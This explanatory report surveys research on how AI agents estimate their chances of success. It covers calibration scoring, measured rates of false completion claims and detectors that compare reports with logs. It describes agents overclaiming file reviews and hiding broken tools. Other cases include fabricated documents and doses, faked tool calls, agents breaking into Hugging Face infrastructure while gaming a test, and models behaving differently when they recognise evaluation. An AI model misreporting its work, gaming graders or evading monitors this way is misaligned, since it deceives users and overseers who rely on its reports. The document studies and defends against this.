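# How AI agents judge their own success and decide when to stop

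## What is self-assessment in an AI agent, and how is it scored?

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to tools, that carries out a task through a sequence of actions such as searching files, running commands or filling in forms. Self-assessment is the agent's judgement of its own work, especially whether it has succeeded or still can. It matters because people give agents long tasks so they don't have to watch every step, and someone or something must then decide whether the result is fit to use. Researchers score self-assessment by comparing the agent's estimate of its chances of success with the result of an independent check.

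### From request to hidden tests

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) follows a coding task from the request to the patch, the set of code edits that the agent proposes. In this task, a software engineer asks a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in to a program.

The agent works in a loop. The software around the model sends it the request and everything that has happened so far on each turn. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both, and the software executes the calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, describes a short session on a similar request, to fix the failing tests in an authentication file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and gets three passes.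 Its next reply is only a message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call, and the loop ends. A run is one such attempt from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of its actions and observations.

The engineer's run produced a small patch that added a missing interface method. A verifier, a check that does not depend on the agent's own report, determines whether a patch like this works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for coding tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, choosing ones whose human-written fix had come with tests. The model receives the report or request and the codebase. The benchmark then applies the model's patch and runs at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with a median of 51 more that check that older functions still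 work. The run fails if any test fails, so, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains, a partial fix counts the same as no valid patch.

The agent must not see these tests, or it could write code that does nothing except pass them. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) kept them outside the agent's workspace and switched off network access. Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks from the benchmark introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), a set of 1,865 longer problems, some of which would take a professional days to solve.

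Verifiers also make mistakes, both passing incorrect work and failing good work. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed every test in the original SWE-bench and found that some were incorrect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. These errors carry over into every measurement of self-assessment, so an agent that is confident in a correct patch will look overconfident if a bad test rejects it. In nearly all the research, success means that the verifier passed the run, which Shakhabov warns is a weaker standard than meeting all of the user's needs.

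### Stopping, estimating and reporting

An agent can stop work without claiming success, and it can claim success without estimating how likely it is to have succeeded. Commercial software already separates stopping from claiming success. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for a command-line coding agent, lists one signal that fires whenever the loop ends and another that fires only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. A run can end without that mark because someone interrupted it, or because the model answered a question and had nothing to complete. In the agent's autonomous mode, the software responds to a missing mark by sending the model a message to keep working, so the model's report of completion helps determine when the run stops.

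The user sees what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A false success is a run that fails even though the agent reported success.

Estimating is different because the loop doesn't require it. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or when the run reaches a limit on turns or spending. Neither condition uses a probability, so researchers have to ask for one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) interrupted agents after each tool call and asked how likely they were to succeed in the end. Kaddour and colleagues put the question to a second agent, built on the same model, that could read the code but not change it. "Self" is therefore used slightly loosely here, to mean the same model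 but not always the same run. A probability that a model states in words or numbers is called verbalized confidence.

An estimate is useful if it changes what happens next. It can inform the choice to deliver the result, continue (perhaps with more turns or computation), quit (or decline the task, if the agent hasn't started), or escalate to a person or a stronger system. For instance, Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a company could automatically accept patches with high estimates and send the rest to human reviewers, but they call this policy dangerous if the estimates are poor.

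An overconfident agent can lose money by attempting tasks it should decline. Suppose a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, as in one experiment by Barkan and colleagues. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from an attempt is 2p − 1 dollars, so the attempt is worth making when p is above 50%. An agent that puts its chance at 80% expects to earn 60 cents per attempt. If its real chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents per attempt on average.

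The choice depends on the downsides of each option and the available alternatives, as well as the probability of success. Escalating a run with a 40% chance of success makes sense only if whoever takes over would do better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish between how much intervening in a run would help and how likely the run is to fail.

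### The chance of success, given what is known so far

The quantity to estimate is a conditional probability. Kaddour and colleagues call it P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and define it as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

where I is the information available at the moment of asking. Before a run, I holds the task description and perhaps the code. During the run it also holds the trajectory so far, and afterwards the finished patch. The target is always the outcome of the whole run. Confidence in single steps is no substitute, because errors at different steps are linked.

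P(IS) extends an idea from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which covers single questions. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". A related measure, P(True), is the probability that an answer the model has already written is correct, which corresponds to an estimate after a run.

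P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, can depend heavily on the text the model is given. In one example, a model with 52 billion parameters put P(IK) at 18% for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the same model was first given an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which contained the answer.

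Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects self-knowledge or just how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models of equal size trained on different text. Each model gave higher scores to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could answer, but the gap was only about 6 points. This suggests that a small part of the signal was specific to the model. The distinction matters for agents because an estimate of general difficulty may look like an agent's knowledge of its own abilities.

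In the engineer's case, the estimate was 72% before the run, on the grounds that the error message pointed directly to the problem, and 78% partway through. A reviewer of the finished patch gave 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs gave 85%.

An estimated probability of success means something different before a run than after the agent has written its patch. Before the run, part of the uncertainty is chance, since the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it passes half the time, 50% is the best advance estimate anyone could give. Once the patch exists, whether it will pass the tests is already settled, so the probability reflects only what the assessor does not know. Late estimates can therefore, in principle, come much closer to 0% or 100% than early ones.

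New information should raise the estimates for good runs and lower those for bad runs, leaving the average unchanged. Over a fixed set of runs, the average of well-calibrated estimates equals the share of runs that succeed, no matter when the estimates are made. If the average rises as the same runs proceed, the early estimates must be too low on average, the later ones too high, or both.

The failure of the engineer's patch doesn't prove that the reviewer's 92% estimate was wrong. If the reviewer's estimates are accurate, about eight in a hundred patches with that score will fail, and the engineer's could have been one of them. We would need a large number of runs to judge whether the estimates are accurate.

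### Scoring the estimates

In each run i, the agent estimates its probability of success, pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The base rate is the average of yᵢ, or the share of runs that succeed. The simplest score is overconfidence, the average of pᵢ minus the base rate. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review its own patches for 100 tasks. Its average estimate was 73% and the base rate was 35%, so its overconfidence was 38 percentage points.

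Average confidence can match the overall success rate even when an agent is overconfident on some runs and underconfident on others, because the errors cancel. Estimates are calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, so that about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far estimates depart from this. To compute it, researchers sort the runs into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. The result depends somewhat on the grouping. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, and Lin and colleagues note that a different grouping can change which method scores best.

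Discrimination is the ability to rank successful runs above failed ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random successful run has a higher score than a random failed one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

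The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If an agent states 80% confidence on each of ten runs and four succeed, its overconfidence is 80 − 40 = 40 points. The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for each success and 0.8² = 0.64 for each failure, and the Brier score is the average, (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. All 24 pairings of a success with a failure are tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

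Now let the agent state 40% every time. The Brier score falls to (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24 and the calibration error disappears. The AUROC is still 0.5. The estimates are now perfectly calibrated, and they are no help at all in deciding which of the ten results to trust. Two other patterns of estimates for ten runs with four successes complete the picture (the ECE here groups runs with the same stated value):

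| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every run | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% for every run | 0 points | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the four successes, 80% for the six failures | 44 points | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 60% for five runs (three succeed), 20% for the other five (one succeeds) | 0 points | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The agent that reports 90% and 80% has the worst calibration in the table but a perfect ranking, which makes it more useful in practice than the agent that always reports 40%. Anyone with a record of its past runs can learn that 90% means success and 80% means failure. A constant 40% can't be reinterpreted this way because it doesn't distinguish one run from another. A ranking also lets an operator accept only the most promising runs, which lowers selective risk (the failure rate among accepted tasks) but reduces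 coverage (the share of tasks accepted).

Lin and colleagues describe a decomposition that explains the Brier scores in the table. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. With four successes in ten, the base-rate term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is also the score an agent gets by always predicting 40%. The agent in the bottom row gets a credit of 0.04, so its score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

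A Brier score therefore means little without the base rate. Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as the chance level, the score for always saying 50%, but when most runs fail, a constant low estimate can score much better. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex had a Brier score of 0.40 when reviewing its own patches. Always saying 35% would have scored 0.23, although choosing that figure requires knowing the base rate in advance. The AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so 100 tasks were too few to distinguish the ranking from chance. A standard statistical rescaling of the estimates lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but could not improve the ranking.

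Such a correction also works only for tasks like those used to calculate it. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), a study of command-line tasks, several models estimated their chances of success before starting work on an easier and a harder benchmark. All of them gave lower estimates for the harder one, but their success rates fell by more. Overconfidence grew from 13 points to 15 for GLM-5.2, and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

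## How often do agents report success they have not achieved, and why?

Published rates of false reporting range from about 0.2% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers count different things in different sets of runs. Some count false successes, which an agent can report in good faith. For example, an agent may try to fix a bug, run every test it can see and report that they pass, but fail the hidden tests. Others count overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. An agent that reports reading 40 files after opening 25 has overclaimed, even if the other 15 were irrelevant.

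Measuring false success requires a verifier. Advani, for instance, compared completion claims with the final state of the environment in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Researchers can find overclaiming just by comparing the agent's report with its trajectory.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Two involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a go/no-go check before the release of a payments service. Nothing obstructs the agent. The files fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it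 can take in at once), and the prompts apply no pressure, though they do ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

To measure coverage, the researchers identified the lines that appear in only one file of each collection. They counted a file as touched if a tool call brought at least one of its unique lines into the agent's context. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final reply and its saved report alongside the list of untouched files, and labelled what the agent had claimed.

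Suppose an agent gets to only 27 of 30 files. Reporting that it missed three is an admission, presenting its findings without mentioning the gap is an omission, and stating that it read all 30 files in full is an explicit overclaim. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims misleading.

Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the untouched files, and in 19.6% it admitted leaving them out. So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, or about 55% of all runs.

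| Model | Incomplete reviews (share of runs) | Of these: admitted the gap | Omitted it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
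| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of any model in the table, but two thirds of its incomplete reviews didn't mention that it hadn't read everything. Counting only explicit false claims would therefore make it look like the most honest model. When Opus 5's reviews were incomplete, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed to have read everything. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review was misleading.

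Each task also contains between one and four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The difference is largely due to how much the agents read. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context, but 1.8% when any were missing. Runs that admitted the review was incomplete missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew about the gap and could act on it.

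Some agents divide a review among subagents, which are other agents they start to do part of the work. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. In both model families, delegation raised the share of runs that touched every file, though not clearly for GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. That share rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. The increase is a little hard to interpret because delegation prevented many incomplete reviews, and those that remained may be unusual.

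These rates describe demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers used large collections and scattered the evidence across files, in part because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may bias comparisons between companies. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if the agent reads one line of it, which is a generous standard. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, but none of these count as incomplete. The claim labels also depend on a single model's judgement.

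### Developers' complaints and broken tools

For ordinary coding work, the best available evidence comes from cases where developers object. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 logged sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes kept, the agent had misreported the state of its work, usually by declaring it finished or working too soon. Typical cases were an interface feature that the developer immediately found was still broken and a deployment that had not gone through.

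That comes to about 3,600 episodes, or fewer than one for every five sessions. This rate differs from the share of sessions that contain a false report, because one session can contain several episodes and many false reports never draw a complaint. Sometimes the developer doesn't notice the false report, or quietly fixes the code.

Over the period, episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues found that this share rose both for agents in code editors and for agents on the command line, but neither rise was statistically significant. The overall trend may therefore be partly due to the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up a larger share of episodes (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors).

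Researchers can also provoke false reports by making a task impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools, irrelevant files or missing documents. When the file-reading tool did not work, agents failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the original in 45% of runs.

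Newer models still do similar things. In *AgentDecept*, an October 2026 benchmark, a user asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to send a resignation letter as an attachment, but the PDF was empty. The model wrote replacement text, attached the altered file and did not mention the substitution in its final report.

Smyth and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks in 2026, along with cases in which agents invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Such fakes are a problem for methods like OverclaimBench's, which compare an agent's report with its trajectory, because the comparison works only if the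 agent cannot tamper with the trajectory.

### Developers' own measurements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. The rates it reports are far lower than those above. Anthropic used an automated classifier to screen episodes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what the model had done. On the same set of training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

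Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 OverclaimBench reviews, but Anthropic measured a rate of about 0.20% across its full training mix. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it may miss a report that fails to mention a gap in the work. The training episodes also cover a broad mix of tasks, while OverclaimBench consists entirely of long reviews, where skipping files is an easy shortcut. Anthropic's figures are therefore more useful for showing a trend than for estimating how often users receive a false report.

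Other measurements also suggest improvement. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June system card put the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The September card includes an audit in which one model probed another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scored the results. In that audit, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than earlier models. The audit's scores are useful only for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose.

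Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own readings of its models' internal activity. In 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1, these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure for its successor, Mythos 5.2, was 43%. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the models look better or worse.

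In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so we can't tell from them whether false completion claims fell by the same amount.

### Mistaken, or misreporting?

When an agent's report contradicts the record of its run, the agent may have made an honest mistake. The record of a long run can be enormous, and a model can have a fact in its context without using it when it writes the final message. Conversation logs often don't show why a report was wrong. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48% of the inaccurate self-reports they found.

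Some false reports look like failures to notice a problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool returned an error, agents made up the missing value in at most 1.2% of cases. When the tool returned a success code but withheld the value for lack of permission, they made one up in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt. The agents lacked the value either way and would have had the same reason to hide the failure, so the difference suggests that many of these agents believed the success code.

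An agent may also make an honest error by believing a subagent that wrongly reports finishing its share of the work, then repeating the claim to the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Other evidence is difficult to explain as error. In OverclaimBench, false claims of a complete review were roughly as common among runs that had read under a tenth of the material as among those that had read almost everything. If these claims came from losing count, they should be concentrated among runs that missed only a little. In one run that Guo and colleagues examined, the log of the agent's search for the dose of the drug Xarelto read "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Anthropic also examined model internals and found cases of what the September card calls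 "knowing fabrication".

The most informative experiments hold the facts fixed and change something else. *DecepEval* (2026) put agents in the same situations with neutral prompts and with prompts that encouraged deception, for instance by urging the agent to proceed and report success. Agents deceived more often with encouragement in all three types of task. In one case, the agent with the neutral prompt truthfully reported that it had not delivered the implementation, while the agent with the other prompt misled the user. Lack of information can't explain that difference, though the experiment doesn't show how often agents misreport without encouragement.

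Guo and colleagues told the agents not to guess and to report anything that went wrong. Concealment fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. The instruction gave the agents no new facts about the broken tools or unsuitable files, so in many of the original runs they must have had enough information to report honestly. But it may have made them look at that information more carefully, so the drop doesn't show exactly how often they had knowingly concealed problems.

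Requiring an answer in a fixed format can make agents more likely to conceal a failure. Many of the tasks Guo and colleagues used had this requirement, such as picking one choice from a list, which left no obvious place to say that a file would not open. When they removed it, concealment fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. This suggests that some concealment results from agents following the format too literally.

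### How training could reward a false claim

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that current agents often try to appear successful and oversell incomplete work, especially on large tasks whose results are hard to check. Greenblatt suggests that the way some training environments are set up rewards this behaviour, which then carries over to real use.

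Grading can give agents an incentive to report false success. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for work it accepts and 0 for anything else, including an honest admission of failure. A false claim with a 10% chance of being accepted scores 0.1 points on average, while the admission scores nothing. If the grader also deducts 1 point for every false claim it catches, the average for a false claim falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and admitting failure is the better policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about single questions. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

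There is some direct evidence that graders have had this effect. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which completing the task conflicted with honesty. Smyth and colleagues cite this work as a sign that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

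After o3, OpenAI tried giving models credit for admitting failure by training them on impossible tasks and rewarding the admissions. The results since then are mixed, so the lack of credit may not be the whole problem. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the requested document did not exist, but it concealed the failure in 72.5% of runs when it only lacked a download tool. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Those reviews were long but possible to complete, so models that learn to admit a task is impossible may not learn to admit they cut a task short. Without a copy of the same model trained without these rewards, though, we can't tell how much they helped.

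Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't require a grader that accepts false claims. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to claim completion would look honest until it was given a tedious task. METR's finding that cheating concentrates on the hardest tasks fits this explanation, but it also fits the first, since a false claim takes less effort relative to real work when the task is harder.

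In Anthropic's training data from early in the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, most of the longer coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. One would expect this of a model that aims for a good score, but Anthropic thinks that most such reasoning does not lead to gaming the grader. The rate of such reasoning stayed roughly constant during this stage of training.

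Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second copy's grader would check the report against the trajectory. If rewards for apparent success are the main cause, the first copy should make many more false claims of success.

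## Can another program detect a false report of success?

Another program can catch many false reports of success, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it can inspect. Programs that only read the agent's transcript often accept a false report that sounds confident. Programs that check what the agent changed, such as files or database records, do better, though they still accept some failed runs and reject some successful ones.

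### False success in customer service and personal apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run succeeds if its final state, such as the airline's database, matches what the task requires. By this standard, 1,730 runs failed.

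Advani sorted the failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. One list held claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The other held admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a run as a false success if the message matched only the first list, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise.

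False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. The total was 616, about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Manual labels for 200 failures agreed with the phrase lists 91.5% of the time, but this sample left out the ambiguous runs, which were a fifth of all failures.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check may discourage false claims. But telecom was the only domain where the customer had tools, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. The phrase lists may also have missed false claims there, because they cover refunds, bookings and cancellations. An agent that wrongly said "your mobile data is working again" would match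 neither list. If every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be 21%.

Agents in Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, use email, payment and shopping apps through a series of software calls. Some finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so no phrase lists are needed to identify their claims. Separate tests then check what the agent changed. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a written status, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. These runs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also excludes runs that stopped without writing a status.

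### Why language models missed it

The usual way to monitor agents is with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's run. Advani had five judges read tau2-bench transcripts, state whether the agent had completed the task and give their confidence. The best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring. Giving the judges a checklist or telling them to go through the transcript turn by turn didn't help much. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, no judge exceeded 0.63.

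Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Its AUROC with the message was 0.58. Three other judges also did better without the message, one of them only barely. This suggests that confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

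On AppWorld, three judges saw only the list of calls and sometimes the task, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as evidence of completion. But all 200 runs in the test had failed, and the AUROC measured whether the judges rated runs falsely reported as successes as more likely to have failed than runs honestly reported as failures. A perfect judge would call every run a failure with full confidence and score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 isn't evidence that the judges were bad at detecting failure.

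Other studies show that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the setting. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge on the original tau-bench. It classified 99% of runs as failures, and its AUROC was 0.43. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the judge had explicit criteria for each task and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 runs.

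### Counting words and calls

Advani also built much simpler detectors. For tau2-bench, the detector counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in the closing message, giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. A standard classifier, such as a set of decision trees, then learns from labelled runs which words are more common in false successes than in real ones. For AppWorld, the detector counts calls and pairs of calls, which capture some of their order. Repeated requests to view payment records pointed to a false success, and repeated attempts to place an order to an honest failure.

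When no task appeared in both the training and test data, the decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. On models absent from the training data, they averaged 0.91 and 0.86, but those tests were easier because they reused tasks from training. When the trees were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler linear classifier scored 0.69 on this test, and 0.83 after learning from 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

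The AppWorld score is less useful than it looks. The detector, like the judges, was tested only on failed runs, and the two groups differed in the status the agent had written, which an operator could simply read. The test therefore didn't measure whether the detector can tell false successes from real ones, which is the hard problem.

The tau2-bench detector did face that problem, but it could score well partly by recognising phrases in the closing message, because Advani had used those phrases to pick out the false successes but not the real ones. Removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs barely changed its score, and a version that read everything except the closing message did nearly as well. These checks make it less likely that the phrases explain the score, but they don't rule it out, since earlier messages can reveal how a conversation will end. In another test, GPT-4o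 rewrote 50 honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success. The detector switched its verdict to false success for only 10 of them.

How well a text-based detector works can also depend on which model plays the other party in the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how much their text differed from the text of known successful runs. The AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when another model did.

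Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should review. If it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are correct. Advani reports that the best judge finds only 13% at the same flag rate, but the two figures aren't comparable because false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and 45% of the judge's. These proportions come from multiplying the flag rate by the share of correct flags, then dividing by the share of false successes found. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so the better comparison is the detector's AUROC of 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

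### Running tests

Another program can check an agent's code by running tests on it. A failed test is usually good evidence against a claim of completion, but a passed test is evidence only about the behaviour it covers. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), some of the tests in SWE-bench never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all of the developers' tests but were certainly wrong, and traced 36.4% of them to faulty additional changes to the program's behaviour.

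A test result can also go out of date. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents, and the records contradicted nine of their final reports, all of which claimed completion. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building an agent, and in four of those six, the final version of the code had never run. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

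To guard against false reports of success, *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence be labeled with the claim it supports and the version of the work it applies to. The system can close a task only when every required claim has a passing result for the current version. A local test, a successful build and a working service support different claims, so one can't replace another.

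A person or program still has to interpret the results. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes one experiment in which all 122 verdicts that models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts behind them.

### Comparing the report with the log

A checker can also compare each claim with the record of the run, as OverclaimBench does for skipped files. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, labelled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra. It extracts the checkable claims from a report and searches the earlier record for evidence, looking for four kinds of problem:

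- misreported observations
- evidence that does not belong to the claim
- overstated success
- faulty technical explanations

The detector scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both results look much better than those of Advani's judges. The model is newer, and the question is also easier, because the record usually shows whether an agent ran a test but may not show whether a refund was the right action.

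*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that makes the log harder to fake. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call with a key the model can't access, so a claim about a call that never happened has no valid receipt. The system caught 91% of 1,200 artificially inserted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of 600 clean responses. Real errors may be subtler. The system also relies partly on the model to label its own claims as observations or inferences, and a deceptive model could mislabel them.

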